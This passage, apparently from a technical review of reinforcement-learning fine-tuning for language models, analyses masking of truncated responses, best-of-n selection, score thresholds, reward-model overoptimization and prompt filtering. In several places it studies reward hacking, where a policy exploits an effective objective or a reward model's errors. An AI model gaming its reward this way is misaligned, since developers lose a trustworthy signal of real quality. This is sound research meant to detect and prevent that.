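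He and colleagues wanted training to improve the answers and not just shorten them, so they tried masking the truncated responses. They compared three rules, with 256 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt:

- no mask, so that a truncated response counts as a failure with zero reward;
- a mask applied after the advantages, so that truncated responses still enter the group's mean and standard deviation but don't contribute to the update;
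- a mask applied before the advantages, so that the code computes the mean and standard deviation from the finished responses only.

A group with ten correct and six truncated responses shows the difference most clearly. Without a mask, each correct response gets an advantage of +0.77 and each truncated one gets −1.29. Applying the mask after computing advantages removes the truncated responses but leaves the correct ones at +0.77, so the group still makes finishing more probable. Applying it before computing them leaves ten equal rewards, so the group contributes nothing to the update, just as if all 16 responses had been correct.

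| Rule | Multiple of ∇P at the start | Overall accuracy | Accuracy among finished answers | Truncated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | m | rose | fell sharply at first | fell |
| Mask after the advantages | 0.4m | rose | fell sharply at first | in between |
| Mask before the advantages | 0 | fell | kept rising | rose |

The order of the outcomes matches the order of the multiples. In the run where the derivation gives the gradient of m alone, m rose but P fell, and their product, which the reward function rewards, also fell. He et al. wrote of this run, "This appears to be a form of reward hacking". The term fits loosely, because the stated reward fell. The policy exploited the effective objective that the mask had created.

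Accuracy didn't improve under the stricter mask even when they tested the model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which responses rarely reach. They suggest that this may instead be because more truncation leaves fewer responses to learn from, which shrinks the effective batch.

That effect is real and can become severe. When the mask comes first, a group contributes only if its finished responses include both a correct and a wrong one. With 16 responses per group and half of the finished ones correct on average (m = 0.5), the chance of this is 99% when each response has a probability P = 0.6 of finishing, 31% at P = 0.1 and 11% at P = 0.05. If the truncated share keeps rising, the run will eventually have almost no groups to learn from.

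Small batches can't explain why the two masks gave different results, though. Both masks remove the same responses, so at the start of training both runs learn from about the same number of responses. (The stricter mask also loses groups like the one above, but with m well below 1 these are a minority.) Only the baseline differs, yet overall accuracy rose in one run and fell in the other. Noise from small batches also doesn't explain why accuracy among finished answers climbed steadily while overall accuracy declined. The batch seems to shrink because the objective changed, and the smaller batch then adds to the damage.

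A developer can fairly object that truncated responses shouldn't score zero if the finished model will have four times as many tokens to work with. The true goal is then accuracy without the tight limit, which P · m measures badly because it penalizes good reasoning that happened to be long. The conditional reward might be the better target in that case. When He and colleagues tested this directly at 32,000 tokens, all three rules reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024, so the mask neither improved nor reduced accuracy there.

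Without a mask, the model also learned to give much shorter responses, which take less compute to generate. After the first stage of the main run, its responses at the larger limit averaged about 5,400 tokens, down from about 12,500, with comparable accuracy. When later stages raised the limit, responses grew longer again and accuracy improved with them. He and colleagues left the mask out of their final recipe.

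### Isolating the baseline

*EasyPPO*, published in September 2026, comes closest to isolating the effect. Its main experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with graded scores, using batches of 512 responses and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The first of its three runs used truncated responses to train both the policy and the critic, the second used them to train only the critic, and the third dropped them from both. The second and third runs applied the same rule to the policy's update and differed only in what the critic learned to predict. They correspond to the second and first rows of the table of treatments, respectively.

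In the third run, mentioned earlier, almost every response ended up truncated. Its critic learned only from finished responses, so its prediction tracked m, and the policy improved relative to that prediction. When the critic still learned from truncated responses, truncation was lower overall and the average reward over all responses was the highest of the three runs. This strongly supports the derivation, because the failed run and the best run filter the policy's data by the same rule.

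The team repeated the comparison on competition mathematics with an 8,192-token limit. Dropping the responses from both networks again increased truncation, and accuracy fell in training and on AIME 2024.

Other results are less consistent. On the programming problems, the run without any filter collapsed repeatedly, so keeping every response doesn't guarantee stable training. On mathematics, the run that filtered only the policy's update performed about as well as the unfiltered one for a while and then collapsed. In the main comparison, filtering the policy's data alone raised the best score from 12.90 to 13.91 on the programming benchmark but lowered it from 64.06 to 60.73 on AIME. When the team repeated the programming run with three different critic initializations, two collapsed. They attribute the remaining instability to noise in the critic's training, and their full method, which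 also reduces that noise, didn't collapse in any run.

Another possible explanation for the failing run is that its learned critic simply became a bad one, because it trained on fewer and fewer responses as truncation grew. The Skywork experiment makes this much less likely, because it showed the same pattern with GRPO, which has no critic. *EasyPPO* extends the Skywork result to another algorithm, a newer model, a longer limit and graded scores. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the baseline is what matters. However, neither includes a run with an explicit penalty for truncation, so that fourth treatment remains untested alongside the other three.

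### Why developers mask anyway

Many developers mask overlong responses to avoid punishing sound reasoning for its length. *DAPO* popularized the practice as "overlong filtering". Adding the filter to plain GRPO raised the score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 and made training more stable. *EasyPPO* mentions that the developers of Nemotron-Cascade, a series of reasoning models, excluded overlong responses during one stage of mathematics training for the same reason.

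The practice extends to agents that work in turns. *Video-o3* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about long videos by repeatedly cropping out and inspecting short clips. An attempt that exceeds the turn limit has no answer to score, and giving it a zero would teach the model to stop searching early. The paper therefore masks such attempts, a technique it takes from an earlier system, Mini-o3.

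In both cases the code computes advantages over the whole group and then applies the mask. This treatment is milder, with a multiple of m(1 − P), which helps explain how *DAPO* could benefit from a mask while the stricter Skywork rule did harm.

The blogger kalomaze rejects masking altogether in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, arguing that nobody filters the model's outputs in deployment. A user whose request runs past the limit gets a truncated answer, so a policy trained only on its finished attempts has trained for conditions its users won't face. In this view, a mask differs in kind from a penalty because it is "the absence of pressure."

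That claim is exactly right for a mask applied before the baseline is computed. It overstates the case for *DAPO*'s version, which keeps a weakened pressure to finish. kalomaze sees a second flaw in *DAPO*: it includes truncated responses in the baseline and then drops them, so the resulting advantages match neither the full set of responses nor the kept set. By the derivation, however, this inconsistency preserves the remaining pressure to finish. Recomputing the baseline on the kept responses would make the advantages consistent but remove that pressure.

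kalomaze's example of a damaged run is less convincing. Open-R1, a project by the company Hugging Face to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 in the open, called overlong filtering essential to stability and then found that its rewards rose while its test scores fell. This is the pattern one would expect if the model had been learning mainly from problems short enough to finish. But the project's own developers reported that larger batches made the collapse go away. kalomaze reads their graphs differently, and admits that too many things varied to blame the mask with confidence.

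Even the milder mask can let responses grow. *VL Norm* (2025) compared versions of the full DAPO recipe on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. The version with overlong filtering produced the longest responses, which the paper attributes to the missing penalty. A version with *DAPO*'s length penalty produced the shortest. Neither improved performance in this setting, and the paper suggests that the length penalty limited exploration.

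*PAEC* (2026) kept truncated responses in training with a tight limit of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of the responses hit the limit at the start, and the share did not increase later. The paper notes that the limit may act as an implicit pressure against very long responses. It had no masked run for comparison, so the result is only consistent with the theory, but it shows that truncation needn't increase when the policy is penalized for it.

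*DAPO*'s length penalty serves the developers' motive better than a mask does. It increases gradually before the limit, so a long correct answer still earns something, and it encourages shorter responses before any are cut off. Zeng and colleagues use a gentle version of this idea, giving correct answers a bonus that shrinks with every clip the model inspects beyond a reference number. The bonus applies to samples the mask keeps, so the mask doesn't remove this pressure toward shorter searches, which indirectly moves the policy away from the turn limit.

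*DAPO* itself seems to have relied on the length penalty. According to the documentation in nano-verl's *Recipe*, most of the *DAPO* experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it overlapped with the penalty. The two do more than overlap, because the mask can weaken the penalty. The multiple of ∇P is m + L with the penalty alone and at most m with the mask alone. If the code applies both and computes the baseline first, the multiple is (1 − P)(m + L), so the mask weakens the penalty most when few responses are truncated.

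In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) defend a more selective mask for programming models. The mask applies only to a response that reached the length limit, hasn't given an incorrect answer and doesn't end in repeated text, and even then only with a set probability. Like *DAPO*, they compute the advantages before applying the mask. The mask targets promising attempts that ran out of room, the case that originally motivated masking, and training still penalizes a model for getting stuck in a loop.

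Their experiments varied how often the mask applied. More masking made responses lengthen faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking everything made accuracy rise quickly and then fall quickly, while less masking made it rise more slowly to a higher peak. The conditional version trained more stably than no masking or full masking and finished with higher accuracy. These results are the best evidence that some masking can help, and they agree with the Skywork result that a lot of it hurts.

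Li and colleagues found that responses grew about as fast with 30% masking as with a full mask, which doesn't fit the simple theory. In that theory, if the code masks a random fraction q of the truncated responses after computing the baseline, the multiple of ∇P becomes m(1 − qP). At P = 0.9, masking 30% of them should leave 73% of the push toward finishing, compared with 10% under a full mask. The extra conditions Li and colleagues used may explain some of the difference, because they change which long responses still count as failures. Length in these models may also grow for reasons that have little to do with the mask, and even a moderate loss of the push toward finishing may be enough to allow that growth.

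## What best-of-n selection and score thresholds optimize

Developers use best-of-n selection and score thresholds to pick training data by graded scores. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring response in a group, so unlike with a length limit, whether a response is kept depends on the other responses' scores. This optimizes a response's rank among the model's other responses. A threshold keeps every response above a cutoff, which optimizes the chance of scoring above that cutoff. Neither rule directly optimizes the average score, and training with a threshold can lower it.

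### The distribution of winners

Take a single prompt, a fixed model π, and scores without ties. Let F(y) be the probability that a random response from the model scores lower than y, so F is 0.9 for a response at the 90th percentile. Best-of-n returns y if one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the winner, and each of the others scores lower with probability F(y), so

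π_n(y) = n · F(y)^(n−1) · π(y)

With n = 16, selection makes the best response 16 times as likely and a response at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely. The median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The formula leaves out the chance of drawing the same response twice. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact version that corrects for repeats, and uses it to train a model to produce its own best-of-n winners in a single attempt.

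The usual measure of how far selection moves a model is the KL divergence: the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. Here that logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log F. The winner's percentile u has density n · u^(n−1), under which log F averages −1/n. The distance is therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.84 nats at n = 16, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

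| n | KL distance (nats) | Average percentile of the winner | Responses that become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 | top 37% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94 | top 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5 | top 6% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99.8 | top 1% |

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this expression as an upper bound, and the true value can be well below it when samples tie on reward. If the reward is pass or fail and the model passes half the time, best-of-16 can at most remove the failures, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a bound that depends on the selected response's probability under the original model. If that probability was one half, the response adds at most log 2 to the bound, however large n is.

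### Three rounds of best-of-4

Suppose a model learns to reproduce its best-of-4 winners perfectly. A response from the new model scores below y only if all four of the old draws did, so F(y), the probability of scoring below y, becomes F(y)^4. A second round gives F(y)^16 and a third gives F(y)^64, the same as a single best-of-64 on the original model. The three rounds take 12 draws per prompt instead of 64.

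Each round moves the model a KL distance of 0.64 nats from its predecessor, but after three rounds it is 3.17 nats from where it started, more than the 1.91 nats you get by adding the rounds together. A developer who checks only the distance per round will underestimate the total. Sessa and colleagues deliberately compound selection by repeating a small step, such as best-of-2, against a reference model that they update during training.

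Real training compounds less, because imitation is imperfect. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on the winners gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL distance when the task was to write positive film reviews. Their method, which uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to match the best-of-n distribution, achieved half of the best trade-offs among the fine-tuning methods on each of two measures, but running best-of-n for every prompt still did better. Sessa and colleagues similarly found that, on news summaries with n = 8, imitating the winners alone raised the reward percentile less than methods that also penalized the policy for writing samples likely to lose.

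### Rank in place of the reward

Much of the theory of fine-tuning starts from a KL-regularized objective, which is average reward minus β times the KL distance from the original model. For any reward r, define

q*(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective for a policy q then equals β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*), so it is largest when q = q*.

Replacing r with log F and β with 1/(n − 1) turns the exponential into F^(n−1), which makes q* exactly the best-of-n distribution. Best-of-n therefore maximizes the average log percentile, and n determines how far the distribution moves from the original model to do so. Sessa and colleagues derive this result. Amini and colleagues reach the same expression as a lower bound on their training objective, and point out that best-of-n is not in general the optimum for the stated reward.

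Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. At n = 16, it is 4.2 times as likely to select a response at the 99th percentile as an equally common one at the 90th, whether their scores differ by 0.01 or by 100. With the stated reward, the factor would be exp(score difference/β). Best-of-n therefore moves the model just as far on a prompt where all the scores lie between 0.50 and 0.51 as on one where they range from 0 to 1. A plain policy gradient on the raw scores would barely change the model on the first prompt.

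The logarithm also makes the objective more sensitive to differences among bad responses than among good ones. Going from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds as much to log F as going from the median to the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this and the insensitivity to the reward's scale make the objective more robust to reward hacking. Using ranks removes the extra influence of a wildly inflated score, but a bad response that the reward model ranks first still gets the highest value.

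*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves exactly when best-of-n optimizes the stated reward with a KL penalty. Scores must have a maximum, and the amount by which responses fall short of it must follow an exponential distribution. A reward model would match that shape only by coincidence. The paper also shows that the per-token difference between best-of-n's output distribution and the KL-penalized optimum shrinks to zero as outputs get longer, if the reward is a sum over neighboring tokens and n grows exponentially with length. At a KL budget of 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response requires about 22,000 draws, so this result has little bearing on best-of-16.

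### A filter that keeps the stated reward

There is a simple selection rule that does implement the stated reward with its KL penalty. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, state it as a lemma in their account of GRAFT, a family of methods that fine-tune on selected samples. Keep each response with probability

exp((r − r_max)/α)

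where r_max is an upper limit on the reward and α is the KL coefficient. The kept responses then follow π · exp(r/α), rescaled to add up to one, which is q* with β = α. Anil and colleagues work on image generators, but the lemma holds for any model that one can sample.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and α is 0.1. The code always keeps a response that scores 1, keeps one that scores 0.9 with probability 37%, and keeps one that scores 0.5 less than 1% of the time. If the model's scores are spread evenly, the code discards about 90% of the responses, and at α = 0.01 about 99%. Developers prefer best-of-n mainly because it avoids this waste by always returning one response per group. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a compromise called soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability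 proportional to exp(λr), where r is the response's reward. This method takes the size of the reward into account, as the code does, and still returns a response from every group.

The lemma generalizes to other filters. If a filter keeps a response y with probability a(y), the kept responses follow π(y) · a(y), rescaled to sum to 1. This distribution is the optimum of a KL-regularized objective whose reward, divided by the KL coefficient, is log a(y). A developer can therefore work out the reward a filter implies from the probability that it keeps each response.

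| Selection rule | Chance of survival | Implied reward ÷ coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential acceptance | exp((r − r_max)/α) | r/α, minus a constant |
| Best of n | F^(n−1) | (n − 1) log F |
| Best two of four | F³ + 3F²(1 − F) | nearly flat near the top |
| Keep if correct | 1 or 0 | 0 or −∞ |
| Keep if correct, remove duplicates | 1/copies, or 0 | higher for rarer answers |

The GRAFT paper's text gives M log F for the best of M, but its formula yields (M − 1) log F, which agrees with the derivation above. Keeping the best two of four responses selects much less strongly than keeping only the best one. It keeps a response at the 90th percentile 97% of the time, compared with 73% for best-of-4, so it barely distinguishes good responses from the best.

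Removing duplicates also changes the objective. If a model generates one valid molecule ten times in a batch and another once, the deduplicated set contains each once, and training on it pushes the model toward the rarer molecule. Anil and colleagues remove duplicates to keep their molecule generator from repeating itself.

### Thresholds and lucky outcomes

If a given response always earns the same score, keeping only responses above a threshold can't lower the average score. It can when the score depends partly on luck, as it does for an agent in an unpredictable environment, a program whose tests fail at random, or a grader that gives different scores to the same text.

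Suppose a policy starts by choosing each of two options half the time. The safe option always earns 0.8. The gamble earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the safe option never passes and the gamble passes half the time. A model trained on the kept attempts gambles every time, so its average falls to 0.5, even though every attempt in its training data earned 1. The table shows what a model would do after learning the kept data exactly.

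| Rule | Share choosing the safe option | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 0.65 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 67% | 0.70 |
| Keep with probability equal to the score | 62% | 0.68 |
| Best of 4 | 31% | 0.59 |
| Best of 16 | 1% | 0.50 |

Best-of-16 does almost as badly as the high threshold, because at least one gamble among 16 attempts nearly always succeeds. The plain policy gradient would favor the safe option, because it weights every attempt by its score, including the failed gambles.

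Researchers ran into this problem earlier in return-conditioned learning, in which a model learns to predict the actions that led to a given total reward, then takes the actions it predicts for a high one. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with one action that always earns 1 and two gambles with random rewards. Among attempts that earned exactly 1, a third took a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. A model that copies those attempts averages −0.17, and more data doesn't help because the set it copies excludes the attempts in which the gamble lost. A return-conditioned model trained on this game scored −0.02 at best. The paper's alternative, which groups similar attempts and labels each with its group's average return, scored 1.

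*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example. One action always returns 0.9, and another returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Conditioning on a return of 1 selects the second action every time. The paper proves that return-conditioned supervised learning is near-optimal when outcomes are almost deterministic and the data contain enough trajectories that achieve the target return.

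Written answers often meet that condition, because the text doesn't change once the model has written it and a fixed checker always gives it the same score. But a policy learns habits that carry over between prompts, and a high threshold favors a habit whose scores vary widely across prompts in the same way it favors the gamble.

The fourth row of the table is a remedy from *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026). It labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its score, then trains the model to imitate the successes. The chance of success equals the average score, so the original objective is unchanged. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes can't make a policy worse, and that in a one-step choice like this one the relative gain equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of success rates to their mean. Here that is (0.15/0.65)², or 5.3%, which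 raises the average score from 0.65 to 0.68.

A moderate threshold can do better than this faithful rule, as the threshold of 0.7 does. Russo shows the same in a simulation with 100 options. One option's scores average 0.9 and vary little, while the others average 0.5 and mostly land near 0 or 1. Raising the threshold speeds up improvement at first, because the good option passes far more reliably than the others, but raising it too far reverses the improvement. At a threshold of 0.8, the good option passes 92% of the time and a typical bad one passes 30% of the time. At 0.99, the good option passes 1.5% of the time and a typical bad one 6.4%. A developer who picks a threshold for fast early progress could easily find it too high later, when the policy's options have changed.

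### Selecting the reward model's errors

Choosing the highest-scoring response also selects for scoring errors in its favor, even if the scores are perfectly repeatable. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Quality and noise then each account, on average, for half of any response's lead over the mean score. The highest of 16 scores is on average 2.50 standard deviations of quality above the mean, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is noise. Selecting on quality alone would have gained 1.77. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

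If the noise in the scores is independent for each sample, training averages much of it out, because nothing in the text predicts it. But most of a reward model's errors are repeatable, with the same text getting the same wrong score each time. A policy trained on the selected samples can therefore learn whatever feature caused the error, such as a style of formatting.

In this simple model, drawing more responses always improves the expected quality of the winner. In practice, it can lower that quality, which researchers call overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The paper fitted curves of the gold score against KL distance for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed more KL distance than best-of-n, both to raise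 the gold score and to lower it through overoptimization, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods.

Recent models still show the effect. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 responses per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and picked the one that a reward model scored highest. They also tested a correction called caution, which subtracts a multiple of a small network's prediction error from each response's score. The network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, so a large error marks a response as unusual. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

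| Benchmark | Reward model | Caution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. Selecting for high reward-model scores there evidently selected errors, and did so more reliably as n grew.

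Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the rise and fall as a contest between two maxima. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of n draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Correct answers usually have the higher mean, which decides the contest when n is small. If wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, their maximum grows faster and eventually overtakes. Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover point:

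n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. With means one point apart, a difference of 0.5 between the standard deviations puts the crossover at about 7 draws, and a difference of 0.3 puts it at about 260. The formula leaves out how often the model is correct, so it gives the scale at which trouble starts and not the exact best n.

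Yano and colleagues checked the conditions with several reward models on 2,878 combinations of problem and generating model, with 10,000 responses for each. Correct answers had higher mean scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They also turned the formula into a stopping rule that uses only the scores seen so far and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. With a reward model that was especially prone to overoptimization, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the affected problems and used fewer samples. The mechanism resembles the gamble under a high threshold, because strong selection favors whatever varies most, even if it is worse on average.

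Khalaf and colleagues offer a more general result. Let t(u) be the average true quality of responses at percentile u of the reward model's scores. The average quality of the best-of-n winner is then the average of t(u) weighted by n · u^(n−1). They conclude that as n grows, this quality either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but it depends on t itself reversing direction at most once. For example, if responses are good between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99th, and bad elsewhere, best-of-n picks a good response 63% of the time at n = 3, 29% at n = 25 and 87% at n = 200. A developer who stopped increasing n when the share of good responses fell would miss the recovery, although real reward models may seldom behave like this.

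How much selection a reward model can support depends on how much data it was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL distance. In their experiments with small reward models, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. Once K passes roughly log M, further selection no longer reliably increases the true gain. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so their bounds suggest that the useful n grows at least as fast as the square root of M and no faster than M.

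### A fixed model or the current policy

Selecting samples from a fixed model with a pass-or-fail checker targets that model's distribution conditioned on passing. Wrong answers are removed, and correct answers keep their relative probabilities. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues take this distribution as the ideal result of training in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025). Among all policies that are always correct, it is the closest to the original model in KL divergence, so it preserves every correct solution that the original model could produce.

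Reinforcement learning instead filters the outputs of the current policy, which changes after every update. Russo shows that a first gradient step toward imitating the successes is the same rescaled policy gradient as in rejection fine-tuning. Training repeatedly on the same successes moves the policy toward the fixed target, but sampling new responses after every step makes each step a policy-gradient step, with no fixed target.

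The two procedures can produce quite different policies. Take a toy policy with a separate parameter for each answer, which gives one correct proof 30% of the time, another correct proof 10% of the time, and a wrong one the other 60% of the time. The fixed target gives the two correct proofs 75% and 25%, which preserves their three-to-one ratio. Under small policy-gradient steps with fresh samples, each correct proof's parameter rises in proportion to how often the policy already writes it, so the ratio between them grows. It is about 24 to one by the time the success rate reaches 99%, and with further training the rarer proof's share tends to zero. Rejection fine-tuning with fresh samples follows the same path, because it differs only in step size. The reward doesn't counteract this, since every policy that is always correct earns the maximum.

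Kruszewski and colleagues saw a similar loss of diversity when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. GRPO raised the success rate on a single attempt, but the original model solved more problems when both models had 16 attempts at each. Many problems of medium difficulty became easy, while some that the original model could occasionally solve became unsolvable. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

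Their own method explicitly aims at the fixed target. Low values of its setting α mainly penalize missing correct proofs, while values near 1 mainly penalize writing wrong ones. At α = 0.25, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method they tested, and it also beat the original model on a single attempt. At α = 0.999, it behaved much like GRPO. They conclude that diversity is lost because of how training approaches the filtered target, not because of the target itself. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task, and they leave open whether the path of training or its end point matters more. In the toy case, only the path matters, because the policy could represent the fixed target exactly.

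With graded scores, a model that perfectly imitates its selected samples still loses diversity over repeated rounds. After five rounds of best-of-4, the probability of a response that began at the 99th percentile has fallen by a factor of about 29,000 relative to that of the best response. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a model repeatedly retrained on its own selected outputs converges to the highest-reward responses it could produce at the start, with their original relative probabilities. With a pass-or-fail reward, that set contains every correct answer, which agrees with the fixed target. The set may shrink to a single response if a reward model gives every response a slightly different score. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting rewards from round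 to round to keep the effect of any single ranking from compounding.

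## Whether reweighting matters when tasks compete

Davis and Recht's argument that every increasing h leads to the same result fails if getting better at one prompt makes the model worse at another. Experiments show that prompts do interfere in this way. How much a filter's effect on h matters is less clear, because in most comparisons the filters also change how much data the model sees or how widely it explores.

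### One trade-off under different objectives

Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 0.10 to 0.11 and lowers it on an easy prompt from 0.90 to 0.85. A small enough gradient step never lowers the objective it follows, so on average training makes such an update only if it raises the objective.

| Objective | Hard prompt | Easy prompt | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected reward, p | +0.010 | −0.050 | −0.040 |
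| Logarithm, log p | +0.095 | −0.057 | +0.038 |
| GRPO in very large groups, 2 arcsin √p | +0.033 | −0.152 | −0.119 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, groups of 8 | +0.056 | −0.057 | −0.001 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, groups of 16 | +0.079 | −0.057 | +0.022 |

Suppose a trade raises one prompt's success rate from 0.10 to 0.11 and lowers another's from 0.90 to 0.85. This increases the logarithmic objective, which depends on relative changes, because the gain is a tenth of 0.10 while the loss is only an eighteenth of 0.90. GRPO's transform has the same slope at 0.1 as at 0.9, so the trade lowers its objective, as it lowers plain reward. In rejection fine-tuning, the trade slightly lowers the objective with groups of eight and raises it with groups of 16. Developers usually choose the group size based on how much compute it requires, but here it also determines which prompt improves.

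More training doesn't help if the prompts truly conflict. Suppose a model has to name the month in dates such as 03/04. The checker accepts only the American reading on 60% of prompts and only the British reading on the rest, and nothing in the prompt shows which. Let q be the probability that the model gives the American reading.

- Average reward, 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), is highest at q = 1. The model then gets 60% of the prompts right and never gets a British one.
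- The average logarithm, 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q), is highest at q = 0.6, where the model gets only 52% right.
- GRPO's transform gives q = 1 again, because arcsin √q and arcsin √(1 − q) always add up to the same number.

The fully trained models therefore differ, and which is better depends on how people use them. With two attempts per prompt, the model trained on the logarithm succeeds 76% of the time, and the others still succeed 60% of the time.

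### Evidence that tasks interfere

Real prompts seldom contradict each other so directly, but they share the model's parameters, so training on some can undo what the model learned from others. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time. Returning to the first problem after the third raised its success rate from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but success on a family of problems related to the other two fell from 64 of 64 attempts to 23. This trade-off would score worse under every objective in the table, but an update computed from a single problem gives other problems no weight.

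*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found a milder version of the same conflict. Training on the full set of problems mainly improved performance on those the model already found easy. When trained only on hard problems, the model could solve a steadily growing number of the problems that the original model couldn't, given 128 attempts at each. But it gradually got worse at easy problems, and its average accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning often raises average accuracy while reducing the number of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, and *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes this to the same kind of interference.

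Similarity between prompts matters too. In *POPE* (2026), adding an unrelated easy problem stalled progress on hard ones, while adding a closely related easy problem slightly sped it up. Training order can also matter. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that training on mathematics before chat left the chat score 9.6 points below that of a model trained on chat alone. The reverse order lowered the mathematics score by only 1.3 points.

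These results don't prove that the models lacked the capacity to learn every task, and a longer or better-mixed run might have recovered the losses. But h still matters in practice, because training stops well before the optimum and common optimizers roughly fix the length of each step, so extra weight on some prompts leaves less for the rest.

### Filtering prompts by predicted difficulty

Dynamic sampling generates a group of responses before deciding whether to drop it, which takes more compute as the policy learns to solve more prompts. Many newer methods therefore predict a prompt's success rate from past rewards, a few trial responses or a small separate model, and skip prompts that look too easy or too hard. One method in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues also tracks how the success rate changes during training, and it needs 83% fewer responses than dynamic sampling.

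Gholipour and colleagues describe the effect on the objective as follows. If prompts originally appear with frequency d(x) and the filter keeps them with weight w(x), the policy trains on a distribution proportional to w(x) · d(x). The average update is then proportional to

E[ w(x) · h′(p) · ∇p ]

with the average taken over the original prompts. The filter has multiplied the slope of h by w. For example, a filter might use w = 4p(1 − p), which favors prompts that the policy solves about half the time. Without the filter, GRPO in large groups gives a prompt at p = 0.1 about 1.7 times the weight of one at p = 0.5. With the filter it gives the hard prompt only 0.6 times as much.

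Dynamic sampling also discards more groups from hard prompts, but it doesn't have this effect. Suppose instead that the code generates a trial group of eight responses and trains on the prompt only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. A prompt with a success rate of p = 0.1 passes 57% of the time. If the code then trains on a fresh group, the filter multiplies that prompt's average contribution by 0.57, because the fresh groups it skips would often have carried a signal. Dynamic sampling trains on the trial group itself, so it loses only groups that would have contributed nothing.

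A prompt's weight also changes as the policy learns. Under w = 4p(1 − p), the weight rises from 0.36 at p = 0.1 to 1 at p = 0.5, then falls to 0.19 at p = 0.95. If w depends only on the current p, the filter still amounts to replacing h with another fixed function. This is no longer true if w comes from a prediction based on old rewards, because two prompts with the same p can then get different weights. It also isn't true if the filter keeps the best 40% of each batch, because whether a prompt is kept then depends on how the policy does on other prompts. In general, the updates in these two cases are not the gradient of any single function of the success rates.

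Removing prompts permanently is even riskier. If the code deletes a prompt the first time all eight responses agree, a prompt with p = 0.1 has an 82% chance of being deleted within three passes through the data, compared with about 2% for a prompt with p = 0.5. The developers also won't notice if the model later loses the ability to solve an easy prompt that the code deleted.

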